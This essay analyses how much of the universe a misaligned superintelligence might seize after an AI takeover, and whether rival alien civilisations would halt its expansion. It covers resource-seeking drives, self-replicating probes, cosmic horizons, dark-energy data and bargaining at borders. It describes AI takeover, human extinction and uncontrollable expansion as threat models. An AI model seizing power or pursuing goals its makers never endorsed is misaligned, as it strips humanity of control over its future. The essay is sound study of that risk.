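# How much of the universe a misaligned AI would take, and whether rival civilisations would stop it

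## What is being asked and what the answer depends on

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. The worry here is about one capable enough to take control from humanity, which in practice means a superintelligence. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* describes a superintelligence as an AI far more intelligent than people across the board. Such a system could go on to use the rest of the solar system, then other stars, then other galaxies. Some writers conclude that it would destroy all the value in the universe. Others reply that it would spread only until it met space that another civilisation or its AI already held, where it would have to stop or bargain. They disagree partly about physics and how common intelligent life is, but a fairly large part of the dispute comes from people measuring the loss against different things.

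No AI system of 2026 could do any of this, so the question concerns systems that may exist later.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses "taking control" to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, where "all power" covers only civilisations that began on Earth. An AI could therefore take control in this sense and own nothing in a galaxy that another civilisation reached first. The death toll is a separate matter. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time, and that preserving the whole Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. So even if the AI treated people now alive very generously, it would still take almost all of those resources.

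### How an AI would spread, and what could stop it

The usual argument for expansion is that more matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a powerful AI will tend to gather them unless its designers carefully prevent it. Olson (2016), in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, took this argument from the AI literature and applied it to aliens. Even if most alien species care nothing for material gain, the results of their accidents with badly designed superintelligences could be among the largest things visible in the sky. This is theory, unsupported by observation, and Redwood Research allows for AIs that have no interest in fast industrial growth.

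Expansion would rely on self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. A probe that reaches a new galaxy makes several more, each of which does the same, and their numbers grow exponentially until they fill the galaxy. In theory, this takes less time than travelling between galaxies. Olson infers that whoever reaches a galaxy first will control all of it before anyone else arrives, and that two expanding powers will rarely share one.

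Physics limits how much of the universe an AI could take. Nothing travels faster than light, so something leaving Earth now can reach only certain places at certain times, which together are called our future light cone. The cone would eventually include every galaxy if space weren't expanding. But the expansion is accelerating, so light sent now towards a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive, because the distance left to cover grows too fast. The distance at which this starts to happen is the cosmic event horizon. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calls everything inside it the affectable universe, a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years that contains some 20 billion galaxies. The whole universe is much larger, and cosmologists generally think that galaxies continue beyond the horizon in much the same pattern.

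The horizon depends on the standard cosmological model. Ord points out that if the universe's expansion does not keep accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies might have no limit. If such a universe were large enough and life had any chance of arising, however small, an expanding power would eventually meet rivals on every side, and only they would stop it.

In the standard picture, expansion is limited both by the event horizon and by galaxies that someone else has already filled, and Olson considers the two limits together. Only an expanding civilisation, meaning one that settles ever more galaxies and keeps them, can impose the second limit. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call such civilisations "grabby" in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. In their model a grabby civilisation grows at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it holds, and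 disappears only if another one displaces it. A species that stays on its home planet barely affects the calculation, however wise it is. Olson (2014) built the same idea into an earlier model by assuming that aggressive expanders end up with most of the resources. A rival is therefore an expanding civilisation that began somewhere other than Earth, and it may itself be an AI that escaped its makers' control.

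### Why most of the loss lies far from Earth

Starlight is a rough measure of the resources available. On Ord's figures, the Milky Way puts out about 100 billion times as much power as the Sun, and the affectable universe puts out about a billion times as much as the Milky Way. The solar system's share of the total is therefore about one part in 10²⁰. If value grows with the resources used to create it, hardly any of what is at stake is nearby.

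*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) turned this into an argument about lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations per second. That gives 10²⁵ simulated people per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If each of them lives about a century, every century in which nobody uses the supercluster would mean losing 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. The paper also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that a computer can hold a person. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and the loss would be more than 10¹³ lives per second.

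Bostrom concluded that humanity should put caution ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so starting to expand ten million years late would waste far less of the future than never starting. By this reasoning, reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but writers now usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, as the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes. An AI that fills the galaxies with something worthless is a case of flawed expansion.

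The argument needs the moral premises that lives add up, so that one more good life does not count for less because many others exist, and that a life counts the same whenever it happens. Bostrom thought both could be weakened a good deal, but they cannot be dropped entirely. Someone who cares only about people already alive gets a different answer. For that person, extinction mainly means losing perhaps forty years from each present life, which is terrible but on the scale of other human tragedies. Distant galaxies matter to that person only if people now alive might live long enough to enjoy them.

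The answer also depends on whether other civilisations will have got there first. The dispute about this grows out of a footnote by Bostrom. He considered only one supercluster, although it holds just a small part of what could be colonised. He wrote that the larger the region, the less sure anyone can be that another civilisation will not have reached significant parts of it first.

### Four quantities

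The first question is how far the AI spreads, since that sets the scale of everything else. The answer could be zero, if the AI has no use for other stars or breaks down before it leaves. If it does leave, its speed matters a great deal, because the volume it can reach grows with the cube of the distance it can travel. Ord calculates that travelling at a tenth of light speed instead of very near it leaves a thousandth of the matter within reach. The AI's reachable region is the part of the affectable universe it could take before running into a defended border. Nate Soares calls this a "universe-shard" in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, an essay he wrote with Rob Bensinger.

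The answer also depends on how much of that space other civilisations would have filled. These rivals matter in two ways. Some galaxies will already be occupied when the AI's probes arrive, which shrinks the region it can take. Others will be empty then, but a slower or later rival would eventually have settled them. Taking those galaxies from the rival is displacement.

The answer also depends on whether one power can take territory from another. Olson and Hanson's group both model expansion as stopping where two powers meet, which in effect treats conquest as impossible. Rob Wiblin (2026), of the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, draws on the AI researcher Beren Millidge to present the case for this assumption: a prepared defender has such an advantage across intergalactic distances that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. If that is wrong and attack is easy,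 the territory each power holds at first contact would do little to determine what it holds later, and an AI that started late could still end up with most of the space. Two powers that cannot conquer each other might also trade, in which case some of what the AI owns could be used for things that others value.

The last factor is how much value each party creates per unit of space. Bostrom gives two estimates of how many people the same stars could support, 10²³ and 10³⁸, which differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. Going from one galaxy to the whole affectable universe multiplies the space by only about 2 × 10¹⁰, so what a party does with a star could easily matter more than how many stars it has. People usually assume that a misaligned AI creates nothing of value, though it might create a little, or something bad enough to count as negative. The answer also depends on how much value aliens would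 create. Wiblin asks whether humans would do better than the "replacement civilisation" that might otherwise come along later. Nobody has any data on that, so every estimate is a guess.

### Three baselines

A loss is always a loss compared with something, and writers on this subject use at least three somethings, often without saying which.

One way to measure the loss is against a good human future. Forethought, a research organisation, does this in its work on "better futures", where the unit is the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. Suppose there is an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving future is on average 10% as good as the best one. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain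 72%. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* uses the same numbers and concludes that the problem of improving surviving futures is 36 times the size of the problem of surviving. People who count this way often also assume that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or some specific very large amount, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. Those who accept this assumption will naturally treat a future taken by a misaligned AI as worth nothing and call the loss total.

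On that scale, near-term extinction counts as zero. This is harmless when the topic is only Earth's own future, but not when another civilisation might settle the space instead.

That possibility leads to another baseline, which compares the AI with a future in which nothing from Earth settles space, instead of with a human future. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism website, argues that the universe may not stay empty if humanity dies out. A forum post, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, applies this to AI. After an engineered pandemic, aliens might eventually settle the space that humans would have used, but they probably could not after an AI takeover, because the AI would be keeping that space for itself.

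The remaining baseline is all the value in the universe. In the discussion under that post, one commenter took the idea to be that a doomed humanity should at least stop its AI from ending all life in the universe. The post's author replied that this was not the idea, since neither humans nor an AI could affect anything beyond our "Hubble sphere". That is slightly the wrong boundary, because the edge of the Hubble sphere is where galaxies recede at the speed of light, and Ord explains that some galaxies outside it are still within reach. But the main point is right, since even an AI that filled the entire affectable universe without meeting anyone would leave whatever lies past the event horizon untouched. "All the value in the universe" would be literally true only if nothing past that horizon had any value.

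The three can differ widely. In an invented example, 10,000 civilisations share a universe of one million galaxies equally, so each has 100. A galaxy in good use is worth 1, whoever uses it. Earth's civilisation builds a misaligned AI, which takes Earth's 100 galaxies and turns them into something worthless. If Earth had produced nothing, neighbouring civilisations would have settled 60 of those galaxies and the other 40 would have stayed empty.

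| Compared with | Value without the AI | Value with the AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good human future in Earth's region | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| An Earth that produced nothing, same region | 60 | 0 | 60 galaxies' worth |
| All the value in the universe | 1,000,000 | 999,900 | 0.01% |

So one person can call the catastrophe total and another can call it minute, even if they agree on all the facts. The middle row is the most sensitive of the three to assumptions. Its figure would fall to 30 if the neighbours were worth half as much per galaxy as humans, and to zero if no neighbour could ever have reached the region.

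The 0.01% is also easy to misuse. It shrinks as the imagined universe grows, even though the catastrophe is the same, and Ord notes that the real universe may be infinite. In that case, if value is spread throughout it, every catastrophe that a single civilisation could cause affects a share of zero, so the percentage can't be used to distinguish a bad one from a mild one. Someone deciding how hard to work on prevention needs to know the amount at stake, and Bostrom needed only one supercluster to make his case. In the example, the amount is 100 galaxies if the alternative is a good human future.

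## The view that everything the AI can reach is lost

On the bleakest common view, a misaligned AI would cause the loss of 100% of the value of a good human future, because it would spread through the whole affectable universe and make almost nothing of value there. People who hold this view believe that the AI would have a reason to expand, that expansion is physically feasible, and that whatever the AI built would be worth close to zero. Their view also depends on the easily overlooked assumption that no rival would get to any of the space first.

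### Why almost any goal favours expansion

An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer, and computers take matter to build and energy to run. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can also always use more matter and energy. Olson reports that AI theorists call resource acquisition one of the "basic drives" of a superintelligent AI. The broader claim, that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same intermediate aims, is the instrumental convergence thesis. The AI in this argument has a model of the world, a model of itself and a utility function, which is a rule that scores possible outcomes. It does whatever it predicts will score highest, so it will acquire more galaxies if they mean a higher score. The word "drive" is slightly misleading, because the argument doesn't assume that the AI has an urge to own things.

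Soares imagines a time machine that performs a random series of actions and then checks whether the universe has filled up with paperclips. If it hasn't, the machine resets time and tries again. It never plans or learns, but the only history that survives the resets is one in which something builds paperclip factories, protects them and sends out self-replicating probes for more material. So an AI could spread across the universe without being greedy, or even conscious, if it were very good at bringing about an outcome that takes a lot of matter.

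*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives reasons for expanding that apply even to an agent with no use for distant galaxies. A faction that wanted to escape could leave so fast that, because space is expanding, nobody would ever catch it. The surest way for a ruler to prevent this is to get everywhere first, perhaps by filling the universe with "police probes" that only stop others from building things. Two civilisations content to leave the universe alone might also race to claim it, since each knows that the other could take it and that launching probes takes few resources. The paper is about civilisations in general, but a misaligned AI that cared only about Earth could have the same worries about its own copies or about aliens.

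The case is weaker if the AI's goals are modest or impatient. An AI that wants exactly ten thousand paperclips needs little more than a factory, although it might want extra resources to guard them. Impatience probably matters more. Ord calculates that even at light speed it would take 30 billion years to get to half of the galaxies within reach. Suppose an AI cares one millionth less about an outcome for each year it has to wait. It would value a galaxy 2.5 million years away, roughly the distance to Andromeda at light speed, at about 8% of one it could have today. It would value a galaxy a billion years away at e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ as much, which is effectively zero. So a fairly impatient AI might still take the nearest galaxies, but only an extremely patient one would want the rest for their resources. Nobody knows whether training would produce such patience.

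### How the launch would work

Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether humanity could settle every galaxy within reach, and an AI capable of taking over from humanity could presumably do whatever humanity could. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people can do. On these assumptions, self-replicating machines are feasible, because bacteria and oak trees already copy themselves.

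The part of the probe that does the copying could be very small. DNA stores about 10²¹ bits per gram, so the software and blueprints would weigh only a few grams. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into oaks. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams for this part, including the AI and its manipulator arms. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a self-replicating machine that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very conservative assumptions.

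Armstrong and Sandberg would get the energy from the Sun by taking Mercury apart and turning it into a Dyson swarm, a huge number of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight hitting the collectors gets back to Mercury as useful power, and that a tenth of that power goes into throwing material into space. They also assume that only half of the planet is suitable, and that turning the material into working collectors takes five years. Each new collector supplies power for digging up more of Mercury, so the output grows exponentially. On these assumptions, the planet is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Changing the exact assumptions makes little difference, because exponential growth uses up the planet within a handful of five-year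 cycles.

Launching the probes with rockets would waste most of this energy. Fixed launchers would do it instead, for example coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with magnets. The probes then have to carry only the fuel for slowing down at the other end, but the amount grows exponentially with speed. Stopping a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light takes a fission rocket of about 31 tonnes. Stopping it from 99% of light speed would take a fission rocket heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore give each type of engine a speed it can handle:

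| Engine for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time the swarm needs to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

In the fusion launch, accelerating 1.5 billion probes takes about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The launchers waste half the energy they use, so the swarm has to supply twice that. It delivers a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the launch takes about 21,600 seconds, the six hours of the paper's title. If the replicators weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take between 938 and 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journeys.

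A probe that arrives takes a planet apart, builds its own swarm and launches more probes at every star in its new galaxy. Two or three generations of probes could take nearly every star within reach. Nobody on Earth could call the probes back, since one with a long enough head start at 99% of light speed can't be caught.

None of this hardware exists. Armstrong and Sandberg show that known physics allows the plan with modest resources, but that is little guide to how long it would take to invent everything. They consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through grows exponentially with the amount of dust on the way, so the fastest probes have to go out in batches of 40. With ten times as much dust, Armstrong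 and Sandberg think that getting beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way, would become "problematic". This looks right for the fastest probes, since their formula then gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ probes for each of the most distant galaxies. But the slower probes need a batch of less than two to begin with, and by the same formula they would need at most about 1,000 with ten times the dust. The fission launch would then take the swarm around ten days instead of half an hour. More dust would probably just make the AI travel more slowly, and Armstrong and Sandberg haven't counted any benefit from shielding.

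### How far the probes could get

Ord derives this limit from a single length. Light that set off at the Big Bang can cover at most 62.9 billion light years. So far it has covered 46.4 billion, which is the radius of the observable universe. Light that sets off now can cover only the remaining 16.5 billion. These are comoving distances, which measure how far apart things are today and leave out later expansion.

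The sphere within reach therefore has (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of the volume of the observable universe, so more than 95% of the galaxies now visible are already out of reach. Ord multiplies the sphere's volume by an estimate of how densely galaxies are distributed, which gives 17.5 billion reachable galaxies, and rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so light from there reaches Earth stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of distant galaxies, have already crossed this horizon.

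The radius of the reachable sphere shrinks by about one light year every year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or about one in every five billion. An AI that waited a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, one that waited 100 million years would lose 2%, and one that waited a billion years would lose 20%. Only after about 150 billion years would nothing outside the Local Group be reachable. An AI that spent 31 years dismantling Mercury would lose fewer than 100 galaxies. The shrinkage therefore gives it hardly any reason to hurry, and the loss would be about the same size whether the takeover happened this century or ten thousand years from now.

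Speed matters much more, since the reachable volume grows with its cube. At half the speed of light, probes can get to (1/2)³, or an eighth, of the galaxies that light could reach, provided they keep a constant speed relative to the space they're passing through. But a probe that simply coasts doesn't keep its speed, because the expansion of space slows it down relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord's cube rule therefore needs probes that either keep their engines running or stop at galaxies on the way and set off again at full speed. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the distances for probes that coast:

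| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Reach at constant speed | Share of the reachable volume | Reach if the probe coasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16.3 billion light years | 97% | 13.3 billion light years |
| 80% | 13.2 billion light years | 51% | 7.6 billion light years |
| 50% | 8.3 billion light years | 12.5% | 4.0 billion light years |

At half light speed, a probe that coasts gets about half as far as one that stops and relaunches, so it covers less than 2% of the reachable volume instead of an eighth. Armstrong and Sandberg preferred direct flights because a zigzag route takes longer, which is reasonable for very fast probes, but an AI with only fission rockets would get much farther by stopping and relaunching. Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts are also lower than Ord's, partly because they count only bright galaxies.

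### Whether dark energy could move the limit

Ord bases his figures on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, whatever is making the universe's expansion accelerate, has a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 in the standard model. Ord also works out what would happen at other values. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are ever within reach. If w is above −1/3, the acceleration stops and there is no limit on how many galaxies can eventually be reached. If w stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, so an AI would have much less time to use what it took.

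Since Ord wrote, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has produced evidence that w changes over time. DESI maps millions of galaxies and tracks the universe's expansion using a characteristic spacing between them left over from the early universe. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report, gives the results from the first three years of data. DESI's data alone differ from a constant w by 2.3 standard deviations. The difference is 3.1 when data on the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, are added, and between 2.8 and 4.2 when exploding stars are included, depending on which catalogue of them researchers use. Physicists usually want five standard deviations before they announce a discovery.

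Many analyses of the DESI data use a simple formula:

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ describes how fast w changes. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (de Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz, 2025) used this formula and found a w₀ of about −0.84 and a wₐ of about −0.58. If those values held for ever, w would rise past −1/3 when the universe was about 1.9 times its present size. Acceleration would then end, and the event horizon would disappear. But this isn't a forecast, because DESI has only measured the past and the formula is a convenient fit to the data with no physical theory behind it.

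De Souza and colleagues also tried a more physical model, in which dark energy behaves like a constant for most of history and has only recently begun to "thaw". In their best fit, the universe's expansion stops accelerating in a little under three billion years, so there is no limit to how far light can eventually travel. This model fits the data about as well as the standard one, and their statistical comparison favours neither. The observations therefore don't settle whether an AI could reach 20 billion galaxies or an unlimited number.

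In other models, the universe collapses. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 93.8% preference for a future that might end this way, but only within one model of dark energy. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls a collapse a "remote possibility". In a collapsing universe, the time left before the collapse, rather than a horizon, would limit how much the AI could reach.

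Even the cause of DESI's result is uncertain. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, argues that the data count against the standard model's expansion history but don't establish that dark energy itself is changing, because a modified theory of gravity could produce the same history. Explanations that fit the same past expansion may predict different future expansion, on which the horizon depends. Other surveys haven't settled whether dark energy is changing. Live Science's *'The dream has come true'* reported in January 2026 that six years of data from the Dark Energy Survey fit constant and changing dark energy equally well, while Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) described that survey's final results in November as not quite fitting the leading theory. DESI's full five-year analysis should come in 2027. The Euclid space telescope's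 team will release the data products needed for cosmology in June 2027, according to Aussel (2026), in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*.

The best figure is still 16.5 billion light years, though it looks less secure than it did in 2021. If the limit disappears, the AI may gain less than the extra reach suggests. Ord notes that most matter may have decayed by the time probes reach the more distant places, leaving little to use.

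### Why the result would be worth so little

Soares expects a misaligned AI to turn its share of the universe into something like "molecular squiggles", enormous numbers of tiny objects that happen to satisfy its goal. He wants a future with digital people and alien friends, and he expects a good future to contain values he'd find baffling. But he claims that an AI whose makers hadn't solved alignment would produce nothing like this.

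He starts from the idea that value is complex, meaning that a good future has to get many separate things right. A short phrase like "a flourishing civilisation" leaves most of them unstated. A galaxy full of happy minds that all repeat the same moment for ever would have happiness but lack most of what people hope for. No simple goal covers all of these things, so an AI is very unlikely to end up with the right goal by chance.

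In Soares's account, training doesn't aim at that list either. Developers reward an AI for doing well at chosen tasks, and it ends up with whatever goals happened to help. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but very few people want to fill the universe with vats of DNA. They care about friendship, art and many other things that were once loosely connected with having descendants. Soares thinks an AI's goals would also drift from its training target, but in directions that have even less to do with human values, because training is so different from evolution. A very powerful AI would then reuse any matter that its goal gave it no reason to leave alone, including whatever people would have valued.

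Soares also doubts that anyone would be there to enjoy the result. He thinks human consciousness came from quirks of evolutionary history that AI training probably wouldn't repeat. He guesses there is a 90% chance that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He says he could imagine more cases in which a misaligned AI produced something good if consciousness turned out to be a very common accident.

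The argument depends on two claims. The first is that an AI would almost certainly miss the exact target, and the second, known as the fragility of value, is that a near miss is worth almost nothing. The first could be true without the second. An AI that cared about conscious minds but not about variety might create a future worth 1% of the best one, or 30%, and the complexity of value alone doesn't determine which. Soares believes both claims, but he calls his numbers rough and off the cuff, and some people think a misaligned AI's future could be worth a good deal more.

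For the loss to be permanent, the AI's goals also have to last. Ord raises the possibility that a civilisation's values would drift over billions of years. After about 150 billion years, its outposts in different groups of galaxies would no longer be able to correct one another. A distant branch of the AI might conceivably drift towards better goals. Armstrong and Sandberg's method gives little opportunity for such drift, since only two or three generations of probes separate the first launch from the last star. A machine can also check that its copies are exact, which biological parents can't do.

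### Whether "everything" is the right word

Even an AI with no rivals could not reach most galaxies. Ord estimates that the observable universe has about 400 billion galaxies, and that the AI could never reach some 380 billion of them. If any of those contain something valuable, it is literally false that "all the value in the universe" would be lost.

"All the value within reach" is a more defensible claim, but it needs the further premise that we are alone. Ord points out that a rival could start outside the affectable universe and travel in, so the region empty of rivals would have to extend well beyond it. A civilisation that exists today within 33 billion light years of us, twice the radius of the affectable universe, could interfere with something the AI might reach. That sphere has eight times the affectable universe's volume and contains roughly 160 billion galaxies. Civilisations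 that started earlier could come from up to 79.4 billion light years away, and a sphere of that radius has more than 100 times the affectable universe's volume. A rival near the edge of either sphere would take only a thin slice of the AI's territory, so the claim that almost everything is lost requires less isolation than the claim that everything is.

Ord gives no odds that we are alone in this sense. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that if we are, humanity's potential future is much bigger than people usually think, so we have much more reason to protect it. Soares doesn't assume that we are alone. When he says that a misaligned AI would destroy all the future value in our "universe-shard", he means a sphere with a radius of about 250 million light years, which is only around three or four millionths of the affectable universe's volume. So one can agree with him about the worthlessness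 of the AI's goals and still think that most of the affectable universe is safe from it.

### Catastrophes in which nothing expands

After some AI disasters, nothing from Earth would spread into space. People might use an AI to design a pandemic that killed everyone, after which the data centres would lose power and the AI would stop running. Or an AI might seize control and then break down before it could build an industry that ran without people. In cases like these, any rival civilisations could still settle the galaxies. If there are none, the loss is as large as if an AI had taken the galaxies.

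Thousands of AIs might gradually push humans aside, with no single AI in charge and none of them planning to conquer anything. The galaxies would probably still be taken in the end. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation stays at home only if every group capable of launching prefers to stay or is stopped by the others. The absence of a single ruler may therefore make expansion more likely, since one willing group could be enough. By their figures, a launch would use a few hours of one star's energy output, so even a minor faction could eventually manage it.

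Maxime Riché, a researcher who works on what alien civilisations would mean for priorities on Earth, suggests training early AIs to prefer not to colonise space. "Don't settle other star systems" is far simpler than a full account of what makes a future good, so developers might manage to instil that preference even if they failed to instil the full account. But the preference would have to survive in every later AI that these systems built, and an AI that stayed at home could still send out police probes. Humanity would also need to be able to remove the preference if things went well, or it would have given up the galaxies too. And if nobody else is ever going to use those galaxies, keeping a misaligned AI at home would preserve almost nothing, because an empty galaxy is worth no more than one filled with things of no value. The suggestion helps mainly if rivals would settle the space instead,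 or if new life might one day evolve there.

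## The view that rivals' borders end the AI's expansion

Soares thinks a misaligned AI would make nothing of value anywhere it went, but he doesn't expect it to get very far. In the 2022 essay he wrote with Bensinger, the AI turns space into a wasteland "at least up to the boundaries defended by distant alien superintelligences". The essay defines Earth's universe-shard as ending at the cosmic event horizon or at the "well-defended borders" of an advanced alien civilisation, whichever comes first in a given direction. A species that can't defend its space doesn't count as a border. The region could be lopsided, with a neighbour fairly close on one side and open space to the horizon on the other.

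### From an empty sky to distant neighbours

Soares uses the timing of humanity's appearance as evidence about how easily life starts. If life rarely starts, humanity should have appeared at a more or less random point in the long period when the universe has the right chemistry. If life starts easily, expanding civilisations will eventually take all the available matter and no new species can evolve after that, so every species has to appear early. Humans do seem early. Soares roughly guesses that intelligent life on Earth arrived within about a billion years of when life first became possible anywhere. He counts this as weak to moderate evidence that life starts easily and that anything spreading from Earth will eventually meet another civilisation.

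Nobody has seen any aliens, but Soares wouldn't expect us to have. He assumes that they expand at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light, which would leave perhaps a few million years between their first becoming visible and their arrival. Ord's geometry shows that an appreciable fraction isn't enough to make the gap that short. If a civilisation starts 500 million light years away and expands at 99% of light speed, it arrives about 5 million years after its first light. At half light speed, Earth would get about 500 million years of warning. An empty sky is weak evidence against very fast neighbours and better evidence against slow ones, although Ord adds that a patient civilisation could hide by delaying any activity visible from far away.

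Soares estimates the distance to the nearest aliens from how late humans evolved. Suppose intelligent life could have evolved a million years earlier than it did. If aliens were common within a million light years, some would have used that time to reach Earth, and humans wouldn't exist. Soares thinks intelligent life could have evolved on Earth about 100 million years earlier, in the age of the dinosaurs, so he puts the nearest aliens more than 100 million light years away. He treats ten billion years as a weak upper limit on how late humans might be. Aliens who evolved a billion years before humans are probably more than a billion light years away, because otherwise they would already be here.

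This reasoning also holds only if aliens travel fast. A civilisation with a head start of 100 million years, travelling at half light speed, could have begun 60 million light years away and still not have arrived. Soares credits many of these ideas to Hanson but says he hadn't read the paper in which Hanson's group models them explicitly.

### The size of the region at stake

Soares doesn't derive his radius of roughly 250 million light years for the region at stake. But a footnote imagines the nearest aliens 500 million light years away, and two civilisations that set out at the same time and the same speed would meet halfway. The sphere's share of the affectable universe's volume is

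(0.25 / 16.5)³ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁶

or about 3.5 millionths. Out of 20 billion galaxies, that is about 70,000. It is only an average, because cosmologists usually treat matter as evenly spread only on scales above about 300 million light years. Ord mentions that a sphere of that radius is about the size of Laniakea, the supercluster that Earth belongs to. So on this view the AI would take a region somewhat smaller than our own supercluster and then have to stop.

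The result is very sensitive to how far away the neighbours are. The figures below assume rivals at the same distance on every side, who start when the AI does and travel just as fast:

| Distance to the nearest rivals | Distance to the border | Share of the affectable universe | Galaxies, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million light years | 50 million light years | 0.03 millionths | 560 |
| 500 million light years | 250 million light years | 3.5 millionths | 70,000 |
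| 1 billion light years | 500 million light years | 28 millionths | 560,000 |
| 10 billion light years | 5 billion light years | 2.8% | 560 million |

The first and last rows convert Soares's limits on how late humans are, 100 million and ten billion years, into distances. The number of galaxies differs by a factor of a million between these rows, so "250 million light years" is one plausible value from a very wide range. The border also depends on who starts first. If rivals 500 million light years away had set out 100 million years before the AI, at close to light speed, the border would lie about 200 million light years from Earth, and the AI would get roughly half as much space as it would if both had set out at the same time.

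Losing seventy thousand galaxies would still be a vast loss. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. On that estimate, this sphere contains at least 3 × 10¹⁵ stars, hundreds of times as many as the supercluster on which Bostrom based his argument. At Bostrom's cautious figure of ten billion biological humans per star, the sphere could support more than 10²⁵ people at once.

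About 290,000 regions of this size would fit into the affectable universe. Soares "wildly" guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If every region had produced one technologically advanced species, AIs would take nearly 100,000 of them. A catastrophe on Earth would barely change that total, but the people who might have lived in Earth's region would lose just as much however many other regions AIs took.

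### Why mature civilisations would settle

Soares expects no significant violence when aliens meet a humanity that has aligned AI, whatever the two sides value. He thinks both will have reached the limits of technology by then, so neither will have better weapons. He doesn't expect even the best possible technology to be able to destroy a civilisation spread over many galaxies using few resources. A long war would also use up things both sides want.

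The assumption of equal technology is more plausible than it may sound, because even two civilisations that began 100 million years apart would both have had a very long time to invent things before they met. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humanity's prospects under superintelligence, argues that a superintelligence probably finishes developing its technology much faster than it colonises.

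In the discussion under *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, one reader argued that even humans without AI could reach the limits of technology within a million years. Bensinger replied that they would reach only the limits of what human minds can design, and that a superintelligence able to steer vast numbers of tiny machines at once would still crush them in battle. Soares gives odds of four to one that a humanity that never built superintelligence would eventually fall to aliens or an AI built by aliens. A peaceful border therefore depends on both sides having superintelligence, or something equally capable.

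An invented example shows why war would be wasteful. Two powers want the same 100 galaxies, and a war between them would ruin 20. If each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each can expect 40 on average from war, but would get 50 from an equal split. Both can also gain from a deal when one side is stronger. A side with a 70% chance of winning can expect 56 galaxies from war and its opponent can expect 24, so both do better with any split that gives the stronger side between 56 and 76.

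The two sides do have to agree roughly on who would win. If each believed it had a 70% chance of winning, each would insist on at least 56 of the 100 galaxies, so no split would satisfy both. Equal technology makes this mistake less likely because each side can work out what the other can build, although it may not know how much the other has built.

Soares also considers the objection that aliens, like humans, might often fight wars that foreseeably aren't worth it. He answers that finding profitable deals is a kind of technology, which ambitious species will improve for the same reasons they improve any other. He thinks humans have already got better at it. He may be right, but the evidence comes from one species with a mixed record.

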